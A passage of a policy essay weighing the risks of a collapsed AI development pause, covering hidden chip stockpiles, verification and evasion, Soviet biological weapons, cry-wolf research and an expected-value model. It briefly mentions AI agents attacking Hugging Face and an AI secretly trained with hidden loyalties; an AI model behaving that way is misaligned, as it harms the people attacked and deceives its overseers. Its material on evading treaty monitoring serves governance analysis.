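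The hardest problem is knowing what would have happened without the agreement, and better records would not solve it. Nuclear tests are well counted, but two reasonable baselines one year apart still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the moratorium reduced the number of tests. An AI pause would raise the same problem, with less consensus on what to count.

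## Whether a pause drives development into secret projects

Counts of tests and warships cover only what states did openly. A pause can also go wrong while it appears to hold, if someone secretly continues the forbidden work. When such a pause collapses, whoever kept working may have the most capable AI, partly because everyone else held back.

Most of the work would probably stop, though. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would leave the field. Even if the guess is right, those still doing the research would be people willing to break the law or governments that had exempted themselves from it.

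### Where the work could go

If a government signs an agreement and then cheats, its army or an intelligence service would probably run the project. The most capable AI would belong to that agency and to the few leaders who knew about it. Outsiders couldn't see what they did with it unless a rival's spies got in. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips in advance. A campaign for a pause could therefore start the hoarding even if no government ever adopted the pause.

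If a government exempts national security from a pause, its armed forces can legally keep training stronger models while its companies cannot. The armed forces would then hold the most capable AI, and only officials with security clearances, perhaps including a few legislators, could check on them. Such a project could also be far larger than one that broke the pause in secret, because it could buy chips openly, take over data centres left idle by the pause and hire researchers who had lost their jobs. If the pause were purely domestic, money would be almost the only limit on the project's size.

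An exemption in an international agreement can do damage even if nobody abuses it. Barnett expects that states that won't let inspectors into military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. Rivals then can't tell whether a forbidden programme exists, and may leave the agreement on suspicion alone. States don't always refuse, though. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites.

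Work could also move to states or firms outside the agreement. Researchers might relocate. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but Barnett notes that the number in smaller countries is growing fast. The most capable AI might then belong to a government or company that used to be well behind. That developer would have less reason to hide, so satellites could photograph its data centres, but inspectors would have no right to enter them. Barnett thinks that diplomatic and economic pressure, or the threat of force, could restrain a few such states, but not many.

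### How much compute a state could hide

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much AI compute China could hide under Plan A. As a reader quotes the result in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip widely used to train AI models. One of the plan's authors replies that this number does not yet allow for detection, and the group says its members disagreed about the subject and remain very uncertain.

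In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, another member of the team puts the median at roughly 0.5 percent of world compute and thinks an American project could probably hide about as much. Astral Codex Ten uses 1.5 percent and reports the group's calculation that a project with that much compute would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

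These estimates assume that inspectors start from a nearly complete count. In podcast notes summarising the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. But someone has to check the declarations, and the record of American export controls shows how hard that is. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

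The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between those figures is about 6 percent of world compute, roughly twelve times the share that Plan A expects a covert project to hide. Epoch AI gets its estimate partly from court cases and press reports, assuming that these reveal about a quarter of the chips that smugglers divert. It bases that guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

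More recent reports also find restricted chips reaching China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, but the records it used cover six months and identify few of the chips by name. Reuters found more than US$3 billion of Chinese computing projects built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026).

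However, hiding chips from American customs is easier than hiding them from inspectors in China. Dealing in these chips is legal there, sellers advertise them, and many probably end up in ordinary data centres that China could declare. The smuggling figures are therefore stronger evidence that the first count of chips would miss many than that China could run all the missing chips in secret. But if the count is wrong by several percent, inspectors won't be able to tell a secret project from a bookkeeping error.

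Electricity also limits a hidden project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 million would need almost 2,000, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. But the computing power chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. After five years of such progress, the same computing power would need less than 200 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state could also divide the chips among a dozen or more sites.

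A state would probably put those sites underground or inside ordinary-looking industrial buildings. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a less likely hiding place because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They find that satellites are most useful for detecting an underwater site while it is being built or maintained. If that also holds on land, a state that builds its site before a pause begins avoids much of the risk of being discovered.

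### How likely detection is, and how soon

Inspectors have many possible leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that supply data centres, checks of building designs for hidden rooms, and inspections of suspicious sites. Friedman objects that much of what Plan A needs does not exist yet, and the same point appears in the plan's own assessment. The parties would also have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors.

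A treaty can grant inspection rights that governments never use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members request short-notice inspections of any facility in any member state, and the host cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Requesting an inspection is in effect a public accusation, and a government may prefer to keep its suspicions private.

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. One model for rewarding them is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, so their absence would be noticeable if a secret project recruited many of them. But if AI systems come to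 do most of the research, a project will need few people and so have few potential informants.

Research on algorithms is harder to detect than data centres are. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to reach the frontier, which would make it easier to detect.

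Nobody has a good estimate of how long detection would take, but a longer project is more likely to be exposed. With a hypothetical 20 percent risk of exposure each year, a covert project would have a 51 percent chance of staying hidden for three years but only an 11 percent chance of staying hidden for ten. According to Astral Codex Ten, a project using hidden chips would need more than ten years, so inspectors would probably find it in time. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a less confident estimate, putting the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at about 20 percent in the first ten years.

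### How a secret project could manage with fewer chips

A pause leaves existing models in place, so a secret project can start from a frontier model if it can copy one. Barnett explains that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a single cluster of a few chips, and that the weights of the largest open models (the numbers that make up the trained system) take up only about a terabyte. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy survived.

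Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year in the range Barnett cites. A project with one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies once had could therefore match what they did after about three years at the slow end, or ten months at the fast end. This progress would slow during a pause, but probably not stop.

Plan A could speed up secret projects by making research public. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates how much of the AI capabilities progress a covert project could use under three sets of rules, and how much of the safety-relevant information would reach the outside world.

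| Rule for research under the deal | Progress that covert projects could use | Safety information that reaches outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors publish selected findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The paper favors the first rule because it would let outsiders test every company's systems, and it relies on the chip shortage to hold back covert projects. That is reasonable while dangerous AI needs a lot of compute, but less so as better algorithms reduce that need, and nobody can take back what companies have already published.

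Distributed training, in which many small clusters work on one model over the internet, would make the chips harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already used it across continents to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, though these are small by frontier standards. If the method keeps improving, inspectors could become unable within a decade to detect frontier training physically. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or by asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Barnett expects monitoring smaller clusters to be intrusive, and thinks a skilled adversary might evade the traffic checks. Informants and records of who owns each chip would still be useful.

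All of this assumes that the project has to hide its chips. Forethought worries more about a party to Plan A that secretly runs forbidden software on declared chips. During the 2030s, a single project like this could reach superintelligence within a week. A party that feared another would do this might do it first. The difference between a week and Astral Codex Ten's estimate of a decade is mainly due to the amount of compute, so inspectors need to know what declared chips are running as well as where undeclared chips are.

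A pause is also easier to cheat on if it starts late. *Additional research for Plan A* says that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated coding, and that starting a year earlier looks good. Once AI can do much of the research, a covert project has less progress left to make and can replace human researchers with copies of a model.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

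The best-documented case of a large secret programme under a ban is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, along with the United States and Britain, but soon after signing it expanded a programme it had run since the 1920s.

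Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. They worked at dozens of sites on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme continued for about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

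Other governments had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took the hospital's records. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. Proof of the programme's scale came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

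The Soviet biological weapons programme and its secrecy were decades older than the Biological Weapons Convention, but the ban affected the form they took. The programme now needed a civilian disguise. The Soviet Union could also expect an advantage it would not have had in an open race, because the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and was destroying its own. Alibek and some of his colleagues believed that the Americans were cheating too. Advances in genetics gave Soviet leaders another reason to expand, which they would have had without a treaty. Since the American renunciation came before the convention and did not depend on it, the Soviet programme might well have pulled ahead without the ban.

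The convention also had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The case is therefore better evidence against an unverified AI pause than against one with the monitoring that Scher or Plan A proposes. Large AI projects need more electricity and specialised equipment than biological weapons programmes do, so they should be easier to find.

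But the case weakens the hope that an insider will reveal a secret project. The Soviet programme employed at least as many people as today's whole frontier AI research community, yet it went unexposed for about fifteen years. Soviet citizens could not easily travel or speak to foreigners, so an American project would probably leak much sooner, though a Chinese one might not. Even after 66 people had died and foreign governments had a plausible explanation, they lacked proof they could act on. Getting it took more than ten times as long as the response window in Gan's example.

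### Why a secret lead is dangerous

If a pause collapses after a year or so, a project using only hidden chips probably won't have got far. Unlike the follower in Gan's example, it would have only a small fraction of its country's research capacity. Once other developers restart, they can soon overtake it because they have nearly all the world's chips. The danger is greater after a long pause, or if the project has an exemption and therefore plenty of compute.

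A secret project can read the safety research that others publish during a pause, but it has no outsiders to test whether its own model is safe. It may employ few safety researchers, because every extra person could expose it, and it may give them little compute because it has little to spare. Its leaders also have a reason to hurry, since discovery could bring sanctions or an attack.

Such a project also concentrates power. People who seize power illegally have usually needed soldiers and officials to obey them, so enough refusals could stop them. A leader whose AI can do much of the work of those soldiers and officials needs fewer people to cooperate. Someone inside the project might also train the AI to serve one person while it appears to serve the state. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that open research helps prevent such hidden loyalties, because many outside experts can examine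 the code, and makes a monopoly less likely.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares several paths for AI, including a US national project that races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
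| Light regulation, much as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Lock-in means that a bad state of affairs, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent. In this comparison, a national project keeps AI away from terrorists but makes its own leaders more dangerous. Two researchers at MIRI, which favours a halt, based the ratings on their own judgement and assumed that other countries know about the project. If a pause collapsed and left a secret project in the lead, the world would have moved from the first row to something like the second, with less oversight.

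A government can reduce this danger if it admits that the project exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reporting whenever training passes certain compute thresholds, giving staff formal ways to dissent, strengthening whistleblower protections, and being ready to abandon fast development if it proves unsafe. A military project with a legal exemption could adopt all of these, but one that violated a treaty could hardly protect whistleblowers, because they could reveal the violation.

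### Secrecy without a pause

AI development is already partly secret. Companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and they publish much less than they used to. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how capability depends on compute and data. Plan A describes the alternative to its deal as companies "racing each other in secrecy", Axios reports. The plan would make companies disclose everything except the weights of their models.

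Governments may also start secret projects even without a pause. Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last, because governments will want more control as AI becomes militarily important. A covert Chinese or American programme during a pause would therefore be only partly a result of the pause. Some of the same people would have been working on AI for the same agency anyway, with more chips and no inspectors looking for them.

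Even so, a pause changes the kind of secrecy. A company normally hides its best model only until the model goes on sale, when customers and independent experts can examine it. Its staff can leave for a competitor or speak to journalists, and it may report its own failures, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it explained why it had paused. An illegal project has no product to release and cannot report an accident without revealing itself. The Sverdlovsk leak shows how a government may behave in that position.

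An inspected pause would, however, show rival governments where nearly all the large data centres are and roughly what runs in them, which no outsider knows today. If 99 percent of compute became visible and 1 percent became harder to see, the world would know more about AI development overall than it does now, though the hidden 1 percent could still be the most dangerous. A domestic moratorium that exempted the armed forces would be worse than an inspected pause, because the most advanced work would move behind security clearances and no foreign inspector would see any of it.

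## Whether a failed pause discredits AI safety

Extra chips, a more intense race and secret projects would all make AI development more dangerous after a pause collapses. A failed pause could also make governments less willing to address that danger, because they would no longer trust the people who warned them.

### Three ways to lose credibility

Campaigners can lose credibility without winning a pause, if companies ignore them and years pass without a catastrophe. A government might also adopt a pause while AI is still fairly harmless, then end it with little visible benefit. Or a pause might collapse after people have lost jobs or savings.

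| Event | What the public may conclude | What officials may conclude | What AI companies may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies ignore a call for a pause, and nothing terrible happens | The campaigners exaggerated | Restraint wins few votes, and the warnings can wait | Ignoring such calls costs nothing |
| A pause comes too early and seems pointless | AI was never dangerous | A second pause would be harder to justify | Safety advocates can't tell which models are dangerous |
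| A pause collapses after visible economic cost | Restraint made people poorer and didn't work | Supporting a pause can end a career | Safety advocates threaten the business and should be kept away from decisions |

Some of these conclusions would be mistaken. How much trust an unheeded warning should cost depends on what it claimed. Suppose an official gives even odds to two views: AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe over the next three years, or it carries none. If three years pass safely, the probability of the first view becomes

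(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

which is hardly a change. If the first view had been that the risk was 90 percent, its probability would have dropped to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a confident prediction of disaster is riskier to make than a warning that disaster is possible.

A quiet pause should change the official's mind even less, since both views predict little will happen while developers have stopped. People may still take the quiet as proof there was no danger. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, and when few computers failed on 1 January 2000, many people decided the threat had been a hoax.

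Whether a collapsed pause discredits AI safety depends largely on whom people blame for the collapse. If inspectors catch China cheating, Americans may blame China and still believe that AI is dangerous. If a candidate wins the presidency by promising to end the pause, the new administration has a reason to keep calling it a mistake.

### The case for lasting damage

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that such proposals will probably fail and leave behind "a much worse environment of AI politics". Leicht is writing for people whose main concern is catastrophe, and thinks even they should oppose a pause.

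The bill comes from the left of the Democratic Party, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, has expressed sympathy with its aims. According to the argument, moderates distrust ideas that appeal mainly to the left and right edges of Congress, and they can block them because most federal laws need 60 of the 100 senators. Earlier ideas with the same kind of support, such as a cap on credit card interest, did not become law.

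Moderates who want to regulate AI can also easily show that they aren't hostile to technology by attacking the moratorium. According to Leicht, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman did so within hours, with terms like "idiocy" and "China First". If condemning a pause becomes the usual way to look reasonable, politicians will find it hard to support one later, even if the evidence of danger has grown.

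Campaigners often reply that an extreme demand makes milder ones look sensible, which is known as the radical flank effect. Leicht answers that the effect requires moderates who share the campaigners' goal but prefer gentler means, and finds none in Congress. A weakened demand also achieves less in AI policy than in climate policy. A weak climate law still cuts some emissions, but a moderate who borrows from the pause movement will probably take up its popular concern about jobs and leave out its concern about catastrophe.

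Leicht worries even more about the bill passing. It could pass only with the support of people who oppose AI for many reasons, most of which have more public support than catastrophic risk does. With presidential primaries approaching, these supporters would take a quick domestic ban and leave the international treaty for later. Developers who had learned to stay out of reach of democratic governments would then reassemble chips, money and researchers abroad. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually favourable, with several private companies competing at the frontier and democracies controlling most of the supply chain, and doubts it would return after a pause.

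So far, the evidence for this backlash is a few days of reactions to one bill. Six months later, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development, which is roughly the milder demand that Leicht could not find, although he was writing about legislators rather than executives. Amodei was also careful to reject a pause while asking for pacing, much as Leicht expected moderates to do. Condemning the pause may therefore have become routine without stopping people from proposing something milder. Leicht partly concedes this, writing that no good policy happens without bad ideas next to it for moderates to steer between.

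### The case for a first attempt

The AI Futures Project expects an early slowdown to set a precedent that makes later ones easier, and to teach institutions how to run them. It also warns against waiting until AI automates coding, because the government might have changed its mind by then, or people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached that milestone after it had passed more dangerous ones.

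The group wants companies and the government to practise now. Companies could reserve 5 to 20 percent of their compute for safety research and publish the results. The government could choose auditors in advance and decide what they may see at each company. Much of this would survive a collapse, because auditors who have learned to trace a company's use of compute will keep that skill after the rules lapse. Experience with domestic rules could also help set up an international agreement.

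But the group's members disagree about whether to slow AI aggressively today. Some expect a clear net benefit, while others expect little or none. They all support a moderate trial. The precedent argument is therefore most convincing for small attempts, which do little harm if they fail.

Supporters of an immediate pause argue that many people who would like one don't campaign for it because they think it's impossible, and that even a short pause would prove them wrong. They add that if a pause may one day be urgent, it seems unwise to try one for the first time in an emergency.

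Sceptics point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments gained practice at imposing restrictions but many people came to resent them. At first, governments could still repeat the measures. England imposed its first national lockdown in March 2020 and two more in November 2020 and January 2021. But opponents had time to organise, and by September 2021 legislators in at least 26 American states had permanently weakened the powers of public health officials. The technical gains lasted better, since scientists had learned to develop and manufacture a new kind of vaccine in under a year. A failed AI pause might likewise leave behind methods of inspection but lose public consent.

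Lockdowns confined everyone, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in training because they could keep using existing models. But they would notice if their pensions fell. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview, Martin notes that AI stocks fell after company heads merely called for a slowdown. Martin also cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and other capital could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. A ban on new data centres would threaten that spending. A rule that stopped training but let companies use their chips to serve customers would threaten less of it, so it would probably leave less resentment if it collapsed.

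### What people do after false alarms

Researchers who study disaster warnings have measured how much trust people lose when a warning turns out to be wrong. They disagree about the size of this loss, which they call the cry-wolf effect.

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states and compared their answers with each county's false alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to report having taken precautions, such as going to a safe room. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44 percent said they would be more critical of that warning.

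These results are reassuring but weak. Respondents reported their own behaviour, and people often say they are more prudent than they are. The average false alarm rate in their counties was about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so little variation in false alarm rates, the surveys could easily have missed a modest effect.

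Other tornado research that Lim and colleagues discuss suggests the opposite. In a telephone survey of 804 people whose counties had recently had a tornado or a warning, the odds of having taken precautions were about 18 percent lower for every additional ten points in the local false alarm rate. An analysis of tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher in places with a fairly high false alarm rate (one standard deviation above the mean) than in places with an average rate. Deaths are better evidence than stated intentions, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis did not capture.

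Experiments avoid that problem by assigning people to better or worse warnings. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 British residents played ten rounds, each representing a season. Each round, they received a forecast and decided how many of their 500 points to spend on protection against extreme weather. For nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, in which about a quarter of warnings were false because even a good forecast is sometimes wrong. In another group, more than half were false.

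When a warning came in the tenth round, the group with accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average and the group with many false alarms offered 305. The difference of about 8 percent is small (0.2 standard deviations), but the effect of false alarms lasted. Those in the first three rounds reduced spending in the tenth about as much as recent ones did. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons, offered 349 points. Its members had learned that the danger was greater than the forecasters said.

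How forecasters phrase a warning may matter more than how often they are wrong. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000. The 354 students were less likely to follow advice when 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Adding the probability of frost to the forecast increased compliance more than reducing false alarms did. Victoria University of Wellington's overview *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) similarly concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond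 if they understand the reason for the warning.

False alarms may do more harm when responding to them is burdensome. *Behavioral Fatigue*, an article on how people respond to pandemics and other disasters, notes many reports of people who died because they had stopped evacuating after several needless evacuations. In Carnation, a small town in Washington State, a dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time, but nobody else came. Others in the town say the experience has left them better prepared.

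However, even a very expensive precaution can still be seen as justified when the disaster never comes. In 1976, more than 70,000 people on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe left their homes for months because scientists feared a major eruption of the volcano La Soufrière, but it never happened. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (2026), later assessments found the evacuation justified. The paper contrasts it with eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand, where officials failed to warn people and faced lasting criticism. Safety advocates who stayed silent to protect their credibility could therefore lose much more of it if a disaster followed.

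Tornadoes and frosts come back every year, so people can learn how reliable the warnings are, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with the forecasts. AI companies and their investors would also gain a great deal if the public stopped worrying, whereas nobody profits from persuading people to ignore a tornado siren. The experiments are a reasonable guide to a call that causes no losses, and suggest that it damages credibility slightly. They probably understate the damage from an expensive collapse, because a wealthy industry would then be telling the public who was at fault.

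### After the letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is the closest thing to a test of an unheeded warning. It asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused, and no catastrophe followed. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

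The public did not immediately turn against the idea. In polls that spring, between half and about 70 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause, depending on the wording. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still 50 percent in 2025. But the rise also followed the release of ChatGPT, which showed millions of people what AI could do, so the letter may have contributed little to it.

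Funding for safety work also increased. In April 2023 Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models, which became the world's first AI safety institute that November. In October four companies that had ignored the letter (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) joined philanthropists in setting up a research fund of just over $10 million. Bostrom suggests a failed campaign might leave behind this kind of funding, since paying for safety research is much easier than pausing. But $10 million was trivial for companies of that size, and the British government had announced its taskforce before the letter appeared.

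Governments first moved towards the campaigners' position and then away from it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England recognising that AI could cause catastrophic harm. By February 2025 President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, and that month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes that year. This was a real backlash, but it came almost two years after the letter and followed a change of government in Washington. Its targets included safety tests and reporting rules, which were much milder than a pause and had their own opponents in the industry.

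The campaign recovered. More than 100,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The data-centre bill, the employees' letter and the company heads' call for slower development all followed within a year. Musk was among those company heads, as was Sam Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter for lacking technical detail.

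This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that one unheeded call ruins the chances of the next, but it doesn't show that the letter helped. Martin gives three reasons for the change of mood in 2026. Two had nothing to do with the letter: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's report that people had tried to use its models for work that could aid biological weapons. The third is the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings and people's own experience with AI, and the letter accounts for at most a small part of that.

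Luck also helped the letter's reputation. AI improved very quickly, so the years without a catastrophe were not reassuring. If progress had stalled in 2024, the signatories would have looked much more foolish, and a later call might have found fewer supporters. The letter gave no date or probability for a disaster, so nobody could say that its prediction had failed. And since nobody paused, nobody lost money, so the letter's history is not evidence about failures that cost more.

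### Two scientific moratoria

Biology has two examples of a safety halt that later ended, one called by scientists and the other ordered by the US government. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone what the group considered the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms), such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

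The accidents the scientists feared never happened, and the US government began relaxing its rules within a few years. In hindsight, the danger that prompted the moratorium looks mostly imaginary, and James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later said publicly that he regretted it. Yet Asilomar still has a good reputation. Scientists cited it as a model when they debated editing human embryos in 2015, and the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at the same site in 2017. The committee that the US government set up during the moratorium oversaw the field for more than forty years.

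In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the United States stopped funding gain-of-function experiments, which might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The halt affected 21 projects at first, and about half later won exemptions. In December 2017, the government replaced it with case-by-case reviews, which were private and covered only a few projects.

Few people speak well of that moratorium. Many virologists thought it had held up useful work on vaccines and surveillance, while critics of the research thought the rules that followed were too weak. The Covid-19 pandemic turned this disagreement into a bitter political dispute over whether American money had paid for dangerous experiments in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote stricter rules.

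A moratorium with a poor reputation therefore did not prevent another. It may have helped a little, because officials already had definitions and procedures to argue over. There was also an earlier precedent from 2012, when influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for a year. But the main reason for the 2025 order was the suspicion that the pandemic had started in a laboratory, which would probably have led to restrictions even without a precedent.

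The difference in reputation may come from how each halt began and ended. The scientists of 1974 chose their own moratorium, ended it after seven months and replaced it with rules they had helped write and could relax as evidence came in. The gain-of-function halt came from outside the field, lasted three years and was followed by a review that outsiders could not judge. An AI pause imposed by a government would be more like the gain-of-function halt, unless the government published its conditions for ending the pause and what researchers had learned during it.

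Both moratoria ended because the people in charge decided to lift them, and neither cost much outside the laboratories, since in 1974 there was no biotechnology industry to lose money. They are therefore evidence about pauses that later seem unnecessary, but only weak evidence about a collapse. The nuclear test moratorium is a better guide to a collapse, and its breakdown did not stop the same governments from signing a treaty two years later. But Americans could blame the Soviet Union for breaking that moratorium. If the United States abandoned an AI pause while China was still complying, the people who had proposed the pause would be much easier to blame.

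## How likely collapse must be before an attempt does harm

A collapsed pause can speed up AI, intensify the race, leave a secret project in the lead and discredit the people who proposed it. Whether attempting a pause is a mistake depends on how this damage compares with the benefit of a pause that holds, and on how likely each outcome is. Suppose for now that the decision-maker can put a single number on each of these, though in practice they may only be able to give a range.

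### The break-even point

Let p be the chance that an attempt leads to a pause, and q the chance that the pause then collapses. G is the gain if the pause holds, L the loss if it collapses, and F the loss if no government ever adopts it. G, L and F are measured in percentage points of the probability of catastrophe, compared with a world in which nobody tried. A pause that expires on schedule counts as one that held.

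The pause holds with probability p(1 − q), collapses with probability pq and never begins with probability 1 − p. Multiplying each probability by its gain or loss gives the expected value of the attempt:

V = p[(1 − q)G − qL] − (1 − p)F

If a failed campaign does no harm, F is zero. The attempt is then worth making whenever (1 − q)G is larger than qL, which means that

q < G / (G + L)

In this case p affects how much the attempt is worth but not whether it is worth making. If F is above zero, p matters for both, and the limit becomes

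q < [G − F(1 − p)/p] / (G + L)

In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent if the two countries race at full speed and 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause with safety research, so G is 53 points. If a collapse adds 5 points of risk (L), attempting a pause lowers expected risk as long as q is below about 91 percent. If L is 50 points, q must be below about 51 percent.

The risk of catastrophe in a race is already 80 percent, so a collapse can add at most 20 points. An L of 50 must therefore include at least 30 points from other harms, such as a permanent dictatorship under whoever cheated, converted into the same units. If only catastrophe counts, the attempt lowers the expected risk as long as q is below 73 percent, even if every collapse ends in catastrophe.

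| Loss from a collapse (L) | Limit on q if F = 0 | Limit if F = 3 and p = 0.3 | Limit if F = 3 and p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 91% | 79% | 45% |
| 20 points | 73% | 63% | 36% |
| 50 points | 51% | 45% | 25% |

The last column is much lower because a 10 percent chance of adoption means nine failed campaigns for every pause. Each failed campaign loses 3 points, so the nine together lose 27, more than half of what the pause gains if it holds.

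Three points would be a large effect for a failed campaign, since an unsuccessful petition or bill would have to raise the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 83 percent. The aftermath of the 2023 letter shows no sign of an effect that large. F could even be negative if a failed campaign leads to more money for safety research, as Bostrom thinks possible. But even a small F can matter when adoption is unlikely. With q at 50 percent and L at 5, the attempt is harmful if p is below 4 percent when F is 1 point, or below about 11 percent when F is 3 points.

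For an organisation that joins a campaign already under way, p is the chance of a pause that its own effort adds, and F is the harm of failure that its effort adds. Both may be tiny, but the comparison still works, because halving both rarely changes the sign of V.

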